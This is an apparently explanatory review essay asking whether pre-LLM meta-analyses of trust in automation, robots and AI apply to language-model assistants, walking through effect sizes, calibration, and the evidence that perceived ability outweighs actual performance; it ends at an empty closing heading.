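# Do pre-LLM meta-analytic findings on trust in automation and AI apply to language-model assistants?

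## Trust, reliance and the question of transfer

Trust in automation is a field of psychology and engineering that studies why people rely on machines for part of their work, and how well that reliance matches what the machines can do. Its early subjects included autopilots, ship navigation and industrial controllers, and it later took in robots and AI. By 2011 there were enough experiments for researchers to pool the results, from which readers usually conclude that a system's performance matters more to trust than its appearance or its user's traits. Most of those experiments predate language-model assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from large bodies of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. It is unclear whether the conclusion applies to them.

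A plant operator who hears a pressure alarm can check the gauge and know within seconds whether the alarm was right. After a few dozen alarms, the operator has a fair idea of how likely the next one is to be right. Someone who asks an assistant whether a new painkiller is safe to take with an antidepressant gets a clear, orderly and probably correct answer. But whether or not they take the tablets, nothing that happens next settles whether the answer was right. Feeling fine does not prove that it was complete, and feeling ill could have many other causes.

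Errors of this kind are rare but hard to notice. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026) submitted 40 invented surgical cases to the free version of GPT-5 in October 2025, each twice with the same wording. They graded the answers against Lexicomp, a professional reference on drug interactions, and marked 76 of the 80 correct. The other four left out information. One, about a patient on fluoxetine and methadone, did not mention that fluoxetine affects how the body breaks down methadone. Every case that failed in one round passed in the other. A patient would see only one of the two answers, and an answer with a missing warning looks much like a complete one.

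KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a health policy research organisation, found that about a third of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the previous year. Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that nearly all those who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful, but this doesn't show that they had found out whether it was right.

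The alarm and the assistant differ in degree. Older automation could also fail silently. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) recounts how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. And some of an assistant's answers are easy to check, such as a line of code that either runs or doesn't. The difference is in verifiability, meaning how easily a given user can find out whether a given answer is correct. For example, a pharmacist with Lexicomp open can check an answer about a drug more easily than the patient can.

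### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and calibration

Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something, and much of the field adopted this definition. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the answer, taking the tablet or leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See connected the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

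People can also report less trust in an adviser without relying on it less. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally on the advice of either. Trust questionnaires are therefore an imperfect guide to reliance, and the older literature consists mostly of questionnaire data. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled robot studies in which researchers had measured trust almost exclusively by asking people once, after an interaction.

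Some philosophers argue that trust requires someone capable of good will, so a person can rely on a chatbot or a chair but cannot trust either. Everett and colleagues reply that, even if this is correct, people evidently do treat AI as something to trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say that they trust the AI but odd to say that they trust the moon. The experiments measure this psychological attitude, which exists whether or not it is a philosophical mistake.

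Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves trust, regardless of how much users trust it. For question-answering, a large part of trustworthiness is actual performance, or how often the system is right. Perceived ability is the user's estimate of that performance, which may be very inaccurate.

Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can actually do. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and too little "distrust". They give an example of overtrust in which pilots relied on an autopilot and failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. In their example of distrust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be right on average but wrong for particular tasks. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of questions about drug interactions correctly and 75% of questions about doses. If the two come up equally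 often, a user who expects 85% on both is well calibrated overall, but trusts the assistant too little on interactions and too much on doses. This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. They use "resolution" for the degree to which differences in capability show up as differences in trust. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust.

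### Where trust comes from

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three bases. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, such as an alarm's record of being right nineteen times out of twenty. Process is how the automation works and whether that suits the situation. A patient might trust an assistant more after learning that it checks a current drug database before answering. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether they had the user's interests in mind. The same patient might trust a hospital's assistant over one that a drug company pays for.

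People also infer one basis of trust from another. Someone who has watched a system work well may infer that its methods are sound, and someone who understands the methods may estimate how well it will perform. The operator with the alarm can judge performance directly, but the patient mostly has to infer it from process, purpose or how the answer looks. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on a single basis also tends to be more fragile than trust based on several.

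Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in automation*, sort trust by its source instead. They drew on 127 studies, published between 2002 and mid-2013, in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. A driver may trust a car's automation on a dry motorway but not in fog, and a patient may rely more on an assistant at three in the morning, when the pharmacy is shut. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system. Some of it forms before first use, from manuals, news and other people's stories, and the rest develops through use.

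Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, object that the situational and learned layers overlap, because people learn about a system by encountering it in one situation after another. They prefer to separate what users expect beforehand from how they adjust those expectations afterwards. They describe the adjustment as a loop in which the driver relies on the system, watches what it does, judges whether relying on it was a good idea, and revises their expectations.

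Their example is a road study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Fifteen drivers who had never used it read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. Limitations that the manual described but the drivers never met on the road tended to drop out of their understanding of the system. Even in a car, learned trust depended on what drivers happened to see, which is a reason to ask what it depends on when users see hardly any outcomes.

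### How to read a pooled effect

A meta-analysis gathers the studies on a question, converts each result to a common unit called an effect size, and averages them, usually giving larger studies more weight. Hancock and colleagues began with 29 reports on trust in robots from 1996 to 2010. They kept those that measured trust in a robot as an outcome and reported enough data to compute an effect size. Ten reported correlations and eleven reported differences between groups. They excluded studies of decision aids, which arguably resemble a question-answering assistant more than a bomb-disposal robot does.

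The correlation r runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two things move together. Squaring it gives the share of variation they have in common, so the r of 0.34 that Hancock and colleagues found between robot performance and trust corresponds to about 12%. A correlation alone does not show which of the two causes the other, or whether a third thing causes both.

Experiments that compare groups usually report d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If people rate their trust at 5.0 with a reliable robot and 4.3 with an unreliable one, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.7. Hancock and colleagues' pooled d for performance was 0.71. If scores are bell-shaped, the average person in the higher-trust group then scores above about 76% of the other group. They treated an effect as small at d = 0.2 or r = 0.10,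 medium at d = 0.5 or r = 0.25, and large at d = 0.8 or r = 0.40.

To compare the two units, convert one to the other:

r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.71 / √(0.504 + 4) ≈ 0.33

This r is close to the 0.34 from the correlational studies, but the d comes from only two experiments. The 4 in the formula is correct only for groups of equal size. If 80% of participants had been in one group, the same d would give an r of about 0.27.

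Hedges' g is d corrected for a slight upward bias in small samples. The Greek letter ρ (rho) usually stands for a correlation that the analyst has adjusted upwards because unreliable questionnaires weaken the observed correlation. If two questionnaires each have a reliability of 0.80, an observed r of 0.40 becomes a ρ of 0.50. A ρ from one meta-analysis will therefore tend to be larger than an r from another, even when the underlying data agree.

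Each average has a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a procedure that would capture the true average in 95% of repeated samples. The interval for robot performance was 0.25 to 0.43, well above zero. For robot attributes such as personality and human-likeness, it was −0.09 to 0.15, which is compatible with a weak link in either direction or with none, so it does not prove that these attributes are unrelated to trust.

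The interval describes the average, and individual studies may differ a good deal from it. Real differences between studies, beyond what sampling error would produce, are called heterogeneity. Hancock and colleagues estimated how much of the variation between studies sampling error could explain. By a common rule of thumb, 75% or more suggests that the studies agree. For the five correlational studies of robot performance, the figure was 3%. An estimate from so few studies is shaky, but it hints that performance mattered a lot in some settings and little in others. The average doesn't show which kind of setting an assistant resembles.

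### Three claims about transfer

The lesson that performance matters most for trust packs together three claims, and an assistant could satisfy one and fail another.

The performance claim is that improving a system's actual performance causes its users to trust it more. The perception claim is that users who think a system is capable will trust it more than users who doubt it. The ranking claim is that performance outweighs every other antecedent of trust. An antecedent is any factor that predicts or causes trust, such as reliability, appearance or the user's experience.

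If one assistant omits a serious drug interaction in 5% of its answers and another does so in 20%, but both write equally well and their users never learn of the omissions, users could easily trust the two equally. The performance claim would then fail. The perception claim could still hold among these users, since those who believe their assistant is good at pharmacology would trust it more than those who don't. Calibration would suffer, because trust that does not vary with actual performance can match it only by chance.

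To test the performance claim, researchers need to randomly assign people to a more or less accurate assistant and keep everything else about the answers the same. The claim gains support if trust rises with accuracy, especially on questions that participants cannot check. A difference in trust close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, would count against it. If trust rises only when the experimenter reveals the right answers, the claim depends on feedback that many users of assistants do not get. Comparing an old model with a new one is a weak test because the new one probably also writes better. Telling participants an accuracy figure does not help either, because it changes their beliefs about the assistant without changing the performance they observe.

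Beliefs are easier to study, but they are hard to measure separately from trust. Everett and colleagues point out that trust questionnaires often contain items about ability; a widely used one asks people whether the system is reliable. When researchers correlate its scores with those from a questionnaire on perceived ability, part of the correlation arises because both ask much the same question. Better evidence for the claim about perceived ability would come from experiments that give all participants identical answers, lead half of them to think the source is more capable, and find that trust changes. If the link between perceived ability and trust vanished once researchers removed the overlapping items, the claim would be seriously weakened.

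The ranking claim requires the most evidence. If it concerns actual performance, it fails if the performance claim fails. It also depends on how much researchers varied each factor. An experiment that compares a 95% reliable robot with a 50% reliable one, and a robot that has a face with the same robot without one, will probably find that reliability has the larger effect, but might not if the reliability levels were 95% and 90%. Supporting the claim would require studies that vary accuracy and the competing factors together, over the ranges that users of real assistants encounter, and find that accuracy has a reliably larger effect.

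Performance's ranking in the older studies also depends on which other factors researchers measured. Early models of trust in automation concentrated on reliability, capability and predictability, and the arrival of AI drew attention to a system's apparent intentions and ethics, according to the review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. A factor that researchers hardly ever measured could not have outranked performance. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, but relatively less for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles, which is one sign that the order may shift.

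## What the pooled studies of robots, automation and AI found

The ranking claim is based in large part on one comparison in Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis of robots. In the correlational studies, trust had an average correlation of 0.34 with a robot's performance but only 0.03 with its other attributes, such as its personality or how human it looked. The average correlation was 0.09 for characteristics of the user and 0.11 for those of the setting, such as the type of task. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), a framework for managing trust in teams of people and AI, cites the meta-analysis as evidence that trust depends on the robots themselves and that people and settings have minimal influence.

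Later meta-analyses covered automation in general and then AI, and performance stands out less in them. Comparing them with earlier ones is difficult because researchers have used "performance" to mean many things besides how often the system was right.

### What counted as a robot's performance

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) published a longer version of the robot analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, as a US Army technical report. Its performance category covers a robot's behaviour, dependability, reliability, predictability, level of automation, failure rate and false alarms. The appendices list every effect size behind the averages, so readers can check what went into the 0.34.

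Five studies supplied 19 correlations between performance and trust. Eleven concerned reliability, and four concerned level of automation, which is how much the machine does without a human, not how well it does it. The largest correlation, 0.86, was for level of automation and came from a 1998 study by Tenney, Rogers and Pew. The next five largest, from 0.48 to 0.69, all came from a 2004 study by Biros, Daly and Gunsch on how workload and trust in automation affect people's ability to detect deception.

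The other three studies found much lower correlations. Ross (2008) contributed nine correlations between reliability and trust, ranging from −0.43 to 0.31, with a simple average of about −0.02. Kidd and Breazeal found −0.44 for reliability, and Looije and colleagues found 0.20 for a robot's behaviour. Two of the five studies therefore produced most of the positive association, which is consistent with the very high heterogeneity in this group. The appendices do not show whether participants rated the machine's reliability or the researchers set it. Where participants rated it, the correlation is evidence for the perception claim but only weak evidence about actual performance.

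The experiments are a better test, but there were only two. Ross made nine comparisons between more and less reliable robots, and people trusted the more reliable robot more in eight of them, with an average d of 0.71. Tsui, Desai and Yanco (2010) varied how the robots moved and found that people generally trusted slow robots more than fast ones, with an average d of 0.74. A slow robot may feel safer, but it does not succeed more often. So Ross is the only source for the part of the pooled experimental effect of performance on trust in robots that concerns getting things right. The effect in Ross is large and fairly consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with the near-zero correlations that Ross contributed to the other half of the meta-analysis, and the appendices do not explain the difference.

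### Appearance, user traits and the ranking

The 2011 experiments supported the ranking less clearly than the correlations did. The d was 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.65 for attributes. Because the performance figure came from only two studies, compared with eight for attributes, it was uncertain whether the difference was real. Some of the attribute effects were also larger than those for reliability. For instance, people trusted a robot in the same room more than one they saw remotely, with d between 0.37 and 1.45.

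The correlation of 0.03 for attributes may also hide effects of personality. More reliability is always the positive direction, so its effects tend to add up across studies, but personality has no such direction. If one study finds that people prefer a playful robot and another finds that they prefer a serious one, the two effects can cancel out in the average. The correlations for robot personality in the appendices run from −0.48 to 0.73. Cancellation doesn't explain all of the weakness, though. Ross's twelve correlations for human-likeness lie between −0.29 and 0.17, and most are close to zero.

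There was even less evidence that users' traits barely matter. Hancock and colleagues report an average d of −0.02 for human characteristics, based on two experiments. One found no difference between men and women (0.01), and the other found that older adults trusted robots much less than younger adults did (−0.88). The average comes to −0.02 only if the first experiment gets about 97% of the weight. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant, since so few researchers had studied them.

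Schaefer and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, widened the search from robots to automation of all kinds. They had 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Across all factors, the average effect was g = 0.48 in the group comparisons and r = 0.34 in the correlations. The averages were g = 0.53 and r = 0.41 for features of the automation, and g = 0.49 and r = 0.16 for features of the person. They had too few effects for features of the environment to calculate an average.

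With equal groups, a g of 0.53 corresponds to an r of about 0.26, and a g of 0.49 to about 0.24. The effects for the machine and the person are therefore almost equal in the group comparisons, and the machine's effect is much larger only in the correlations. This is possibly because people who like a system tend to rate everything about it highly, including its reliability and their own trust in it, which inflates the correlation between those two ratings. Random assignment removes much of this problem. The figure for automation covers the system as a whole, so it does not isolate accuracy.

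In *Evolving Trust in Robots*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021) updated the first robot analysis, from 2011, with newer studies. They found significant predictors of trust in all three categories (the human, the robot and the context), including several that the earlier analysis had not found. The weak results for the human and the context in 2011 seem partly due to a lack of data.

Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar result for AI. They pooled 65 articles and found that the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. Reliability and anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a machine, were significant predictors. The researchers concluded that some factors that influence trust are unrelated to how well the AI performs. A significant effect can still be small, so performance may still be the strongest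 predictor. But the findings do rule out the stronger reading of the 2011 results, that little besides the machine matters.

*Talking body*, a study of how an artificial agent's body and voice affect people's perceptions, summarises two meta-analyses of human-likeness. One covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants and found a medium-sized positive effect on trust. The other covered robots, chatbots and other AI that serve customers, in 108 samples with about 11,000 people, and also found a positive effect. According to *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, reviews generally treat the automation's own characteristics as most influential, but these include human-likeness as well as reliability. A review that finds these characteristics matter most therefore doesn't necessarily show that performance matters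 most.

The most detailed figures on AI come from Yu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*. Yu searched seven databases for work published up to April 2023 and included 104 articles, containing 120 studies and 592 effect sizes. Yu excluded another 67 articles because they did not report figures that could be converted into correlations. Yu corrected the results for unreliable questionnaires, so the averages are values of ρ. The table gives the averages most relevant to the ranking.

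| Antecedent of trust in AI | Studies | ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | 8 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Attitude toward technology | 8 | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Social influence | 9 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Information quality | 23 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Anthropomorphism | 27 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Perceived benevolence | 6 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |
| Transparency | 66 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
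| Performance | 68 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Experience with AI | 24 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Perceived integrity | 12 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| Age | 22 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Performance ranks far from the top of the table. Its interval overlaps with those for anthropomorphism, transparency and information quality, so we can't conclude that any of these has overtaken it. Social influence, which is a person's impression that people important to them think they should use the AI, ranks higher by a margin too wide for chance. But social influence and trust were both measured with questionnaires answered by the same people, while many of the performance results come from experiments, so part of this gap may reflect the difference in method. The table doesn't support the idea that performance outweighs everything else, and it doesn't establish a different order with much confidence.

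Yu's information quality category includes how rich, precise and personalised the AI's information is. A reader can judge most of this without knowing whether the information is true, so the category is not the same as accuracy, despite its name. For example, an answer that gives a dose to the nearest milligram is precise even if the dose is wrong.

### Actual performance and perceived ability

Yu defines performance as the AI's competence at its assigned task. The category includes accuracy, which a researcher can set, as well as perceived usefulness and ease of use, which are participants' opinions. An experiment that sets an algorithm's accuracy at 60% or 90% would count, and so would a survey that asks people whether they find their voice assistant useful, but only the experiment directly tests the performance claim.

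Splitting the studies by design partly separates the two. The average correlation (ρ) between performance and trust was 0.36 in 38 correlational studies and 0.15 in 29 experimental ones. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.15 is equivalent to a d of about 0.30, less than half of what Ross found for reliable robots. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the better-performing system would trust it more than about 62% of people with the worse one trust theirs, compared with 50% if performance had no effect.

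The two groups of studies are not fully separate, because an experiment about something else, such as explanations, can still contribute a questionnaire correlation between usefulness and trust. Yu's two checks on the difference also gave conflicting results. The confidence intervals do not overlap (0.25 to 0.47 for correlational studies and 0.09 to 0.20 for experiments), but a regression that tested the difference directly was far from significant. Still, if opinions about a system and trust in it share a common source, we would expect a smaller effect in experiments.

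Results also vary a great deal within the performance category. Yu estimates that 80% of the true effects lie between −0.09 and 0.56, so people trusted better systems much more in some settings and hardly responded to performance in others. Differences in how much researchers varied performance, and in what participants saw, could partly explain this. An experiment that shows people the right answer after every trial tests something different from one that never does, and the pooled figure combines both kinds in whatever proportion researchers happened to run them.

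Performance correlated more strongly with trust measured as an attitude (average ρ of 0.28 in 42 studies) than with trust measured as behaviour, such as following the AI's suggestions (0.14 in 13 studies), but as with study design, the regression found no significant difference. Yu's correction for unreliable questionnaires raises only the attitude figure, but it is too small to explain the gap. With the reliability of 0.88 that Yu typically assumed where a study reported none, correcting both variables raises a correlation by about 14%, which would turn 0.14 into 0.16. Someone planning for how people will use a system should probably expect the smaller correlation.

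People who trusted an AI more tended to do worse on the task themselves, with an average ρ of −0.38 across four effects from two articles. In one of the articles, by Bucinca and colleagues, people designed nutritious meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more relied more on its wrong predictions and did worse. This result is an example of poor calibration, but Yu urges caution because it depends on how often the AI was wrong in those particular studies.

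Perceived ability correlates with trust much more strongly than performance does, with a ρ of 0.70 from eight studies and 2,389 people. Squaring the correlations shows that perceived ability shares 49% of its variation with trust, compared with about 6% for performance. The correction accounts for little of this gap, since the uncorrected correlations are 0.64 and 0.23. The correlation between perceived ability and trust varies only modestly between settings, with 80% of the true effects between 0.56 and 0.85.

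Overlap between the questions on perceived ability and trust may inflate the 0.70. Yu's sample item for perceived ability describes the AI as "very capable and proficient", and one of the sample items for trust describes it as approaching its task with professionalism and dedication. Yu also found that some trust scales mix beliefs about reliability with intentions to rely on the system.

Yu's other figures count against part of this objection. If people gave high marks to everything about an AI they liked, its perceived benevolence (whether it wants to do good to the user) and integrity (whether it sticks to acceptable principles) should correlate with trust about as strongly as ability does, but those correlations are only 0.27 and 0.20. A general tendency to answer favourably therefore cannot explain most of the 0.70. Overlap between questions about ability and questions about trust is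 harder to rule out.

A rough calculation suggests how loosely perceived ability may follow actual performance. Suppose that better performance raises trust only by making people think that the system is more able. The correlation between performance and trust is then the product of two others, one between performance and perceived ability (call it x) and one between perceived ability and trust:

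0.15 = x × 0.70, so x ≈ 0.21

On these numbers, differences in performance account for about 4% of the variation in how capable people think a system is. If overlapping questions have inflated the 0.70, and the true value is 0.50, then x is 0.30 and the share is 9%. The result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the inputs come from different studies and Yu's experimental figure is not a pure measure of accuracy. It might also be low because researchers compared systems that differed little in performance. People who think a system is capable usually trust it, but the estimate still casts doubt on whether they can tell which systems are capable.

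### How much of the evidence concerned chatbots

Kaplan and colleagues compared four kinds of AI: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms with no body. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) report that the known antecedents of trust had their smallest effects for chatbots in that meta-analysis, but they give no figures. Everett and colleagues describe a similar pattern for performance.

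Small effects could mean that trust in chatbots depends on things researchers had not yet measured, that the chatbots in these studies were too alike for differences in quality to show, or that the studies were few and noisy. Kaplan and colleagues' paper went online in May 2021, about eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most chatbots that the public used in those years matched a request to a script or a stored reply. A customer who asked one to change a delivery date would often find out within a minute whether it had understood. An assistant that writes a fluent answer to nearly any question gives its user much less evidence of whether it has understood, so even exact figures for the older chatbots would be a poor guide to trust in it.

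Yu's search ended in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. Yu leaves out generative AI because little research on ChatGPT had appeared by then. The search terms included "machine learning", "expert system" and "intelligent agent", but not "chatbot" or "language model". The conversational systems in the corpus are voice assistants and earlier chatbots, which Yu groups with other "virtual" AI that has an identity but no physical presence.

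Some antecedents were related to trust differently for virtual AI. Experience with AI had a ρ of 0.39 with trust in virtual AI (six studies), but only 0.09 with trust in AI embedded in other software (17 studies). A favourable attitude towards AI was also more closely related to trust in virtual AI (0.28) than in embedded AI (0.12). The relationship was strongest for robots (0.77), but that figure comes from three studies with 213 people in total. If assistants resemble virtual AI in this respect, their users' backgrounds may matter more to trust than the early robot results suggest. Yu does not report different effects of performance by type of AI. This fits poorly with the small chatbot effects in the 2021 meta-analysis, and the systems in both sets of studies are too different from today's assistants to settle the question.

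Yu also tested whether effects changed with the year of publication, and found that most did not. This mildly supports applying the findings to language-model assistants, since AI changed a good deal over the period. The corpus goes back to at least 2001, but much of it appeared between 2018 and 2023, so the regression mostly covers a short span of years. The corpus also ends just before the shift to language-model assistants, and a flat trend among systems that sort CVs, flag tumours and drive cars is weak evidence about systems that write.

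### What there is to transfer

The perception claim is the strongest of the three. The link between perceived ability and trust is large and fairly steady across studies, and it holds up when ability is compared with benevolence and integrity. There is also no obvious reason for it to depend on the kind of machine. A patient who thinks an assistant knows pharmacology has a reason to trust it, whether the belief came from a track record, a friend's recommendation or the tone of the last answer.

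There is moderate support for the claim that improving a system's performance raises trust. The effect seems fairly large in one set of robot experiments, smaller in the wider research on AI, and smaller still for behaviour. It presumably depends on people noticing the improvement, so the average from the older studies is best read as an average across whatever evidence of performance participants happened to receive. If users never discover an assistant's errors, the effect could be close to zero without contradicting any of the pooled studies.

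The ranking claim was already in dispute before language models. It looked strongest in a handful of correlational studies of robots, two of which accounted for most of the effect, and it weakened as researchers gathered more experiments and measured more antecedents of trust. So if warmth or fluency turns out to affect trust in an assistant more than accuracy does, that will not overturn a settled finding about older machines.

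## What reviews of trust in chatbots and generative AI found

The pooled studies of older AI end at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Later reviews cover systems closer to today's assistants, but most combine language models with voice assistants, scripted customer-service bots or medical software and report one combined result. In much of the research they cover, people also rate an assistant's quality and their trust in it on the same questionnaire, which makes it hard to tell whether people trust more accurate assistants more.

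### Reviews that list antecedents

Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 journal articles published before December 2023, out of 1,283 search results. They included only studies that measured trust with a multi-item questionnaire, because several items usually measure a complex attitude more reliably than one. This excluded studies that only recorded whether people followed an AI's advice, so the review provides little evidence about reliance. The articles cover chatbots, spam detectors, online health insurance, content moderation and government decisions. The search ended a year after ChatGPT's release, and journals take months to publish, so language models probably account for only a small part of the evidence.

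In one of the 45 studies, people who received no information about an AI's performance reported more trust in it than people who received some, regardless of how the researchers framed the information. Perhaps users assume that a system works well until something makes them think about its error rate.

Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, reviewed 40 articles and sorted the predictors of trust into five groups, covering the user, the machine, the interaction, social factors and the context. They found that researchers define and measure trust inconsistently, and they called for studies that follow users over time. Their review is about AI chatbots in general, a term that also covers many systems older than ChatGPT.

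*The Architecture of AI-Trust*, a conference paper covering 57 peer-reviewed studies, divides the antecedents of trust into user-based, context-based and dynamic factors, and lists five bases for trust: cognitive, emotional, moral, institutional and transitive. A patient might trust a hospital's assistant without having seen it get anything right, either because of the hospital's reputation (institutional trust) or because a doctor recommended it (transitive trust).

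Two reviews deal with generative AI in education. Lelescu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust in generative AI for higher education institutions*, found 37 relevant articles on university educators from 2019 to August 2024. They group the influences on educators' trust into individual factors (such as beliefs about teaching and a sense of control), institutional strategies (such as training and policies) and the socio-ethical context. The tool's accuracy is not one of the three groups. Rahman, Chew and Khandakar (2026), in *Trust and Distrust in Educational Generative Artificial Intelligence*, include characteristics of the AI as well as those of the learner, the task and the environment. They also ask when learners' confidence matches the system's reliability, and they want researchers to look beyond whether students adopt the tools.

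These reviews are useful for finding out what researchers have studied, but they list antecedents of trust without effect sizes, which are needed to test the ranking claim. Ng and Zhang's scheme, for example, puts social factors and machine factors in separate groups, and would do so even if one mattered ten times as much as the other.

### Usefulness and human-likeness in the newer meta-analyses

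Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, pooled 65 articles on AI assistants, with 44,803 participants. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the 2021 meta-analysis, also covers 65 articles but is a separate project. Zhang and colleagues searched for work published from 2015 to July 2024 and included only systems that could hold a conversation in text or speech. Their sample could therefore include assistants such as Siri as well as ChatGPT, and they did not analyse language models separately.

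Trust correlated most strongly with social influence (0.445), social presence, or the sense of dealing with another social being (0.440), the product's performance (0.430) and perceived usefulness (0.421). The order of these four means very little, because the correlations differ by less than 0.03 and results vary widely across the underlying studies. Anthropomorphism had a weaker correlation with trust, at 0.281.

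Gupta and Chauhan (2026), in *Bridging the trust gap*, pooled 40 publications on chatbots that appeared up to December 2024 and found support for two routes to trust. On the cognitive route, people trust a chatbot that they find useful, easy to use and good at providing a service. On the affective route, people trust a chatbot more because features such as empathetic responses, interactivity and social presence make it seem more human. Like Zhang and colleagues, Gupta and Chauhan compared groups of studies by culture, not by whether the chatbots were scripted or used language models.

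*From Tools to Agents*, by Li, Lai and Wang (2025), covers 287 effect sizes from 136 experimental studies with about 119,000 people. The studies compared acceptance of an AI with acceptance of a human doing the same job, where acceptance includes both favourable attitudes and decisions to use the AI or human. On average, people were slightly less accepting of the AI than of the human (d = −0.15). Li and colleagues also examined which features of the AI were associated with higher or lower acceptance. Only 37 of the effect sizes, about 13%, concerned general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT.

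*Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the newer meta-analyses that covers just a language-model assistant. It pooled 30 studies with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. Its outcome is the intention to use ChatGPT, not trust. No meta-analysis limited to language models appears to have measured what predicts trust yet.

The table lists these estimates alongside those from Yu's thesis on older AI. The scales differ, as Yu's estimates are values of ρ and those from Li and colleagues are differences in d between experiments with and without the feature.

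| Synthesis | Outcome | Ability or usefulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | Trust in AI | Perceived ability 0.70; performance 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trust in AI assistants | Performance 0.43; usefulness 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | Acceptance of AI relative to a human | Capability +0.48 | −0.38 |
| Santini and colleagues | Intention to use ChatGPT | Usefulness 0.56 | Too few studies to pool |

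Beliefs about an AI's ability or usefulness have a larger positive association than human-likeness does in all three sets of results that include both. This again supports the perception claim, now with evidence that includes some language models, but it offers much less support for the performance claim. Li and colleagues counted an AI as capable when people perceived it as better than humans at the task, and acceptance was substantially higher when they did. They also recorded whether the AI's results were reliable, with few errors, and found no detectable effect (−0.08), though their yes-or-no coding may have missed a gradual one. Still, the contrast is what we would expect if people respond more to a reputation for ability than to a record of few errors.

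The estimates for human-likeness differ in direction. Zhang and colleagues' positive estimate comes mostly from studies that correlated people's opinions of an assistant with their trust in it. People who already trust an assistant may come to see it as more human, which would produce a positive correlation even if human-likeness doesn't create trust. Li and colleagues compared experiments in which the AI looked or spoke like a human with experiments in which it didn't. Those experiments also differed in other ways, and only 18 effect sizes involved a human-like AI. Considered alone, human-likeness had a small negative effect that chance could explain (−0.15, p = 0.27). The effect became clearly negative only after they adjusted for other features of the AI, the task and the participants. It stayed negative in their further checks, but 18 effect sizes are few for that many adjustments.

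The correlates of trust also varied with the assistant's purpose. In what Zhang and colleagues call utilitarian settings, such as healthcare and finance, trust correlated more strongly with performance (0.577) than with anthropomorphism (0.158). In hedonic settings, such as shopping and household assistants, it correlated more strongly with anthropomorphism (0.348) than with performance (0.289). Older products tended to belong to one setting or the other, but someone can now ask a single assistant about a mortgage and then chat to it about a film, so it's unclear which correlations would apply to their trust in it.

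Culture is a less dependable explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that usefulness was much more closely related to trust in Eastern countries (0.694) than in Western ones (0.233), but Gupta and Chauhan found that usefulness had a stronger effect in Western cultures. Both meta-analyses found that anthropomorphism matters more to trust in the East.

Ability and human-likeness may also not be separate antecedents of trust. Gupta and Chauhan class a chatbot's intelligence as a human-like feature. A chatbot study reviewed by Aquilino and colleagues treated perceived competence as one of three human-like attributes and found that, of the three, it had the largest effect on trust. If a fluent explanation makes an assistant seem both clever and human, whether researchers class fluency as ability or human-likeness will partly determine which appears to affect trust more.

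### Why performance expectancy does not measure accuracy

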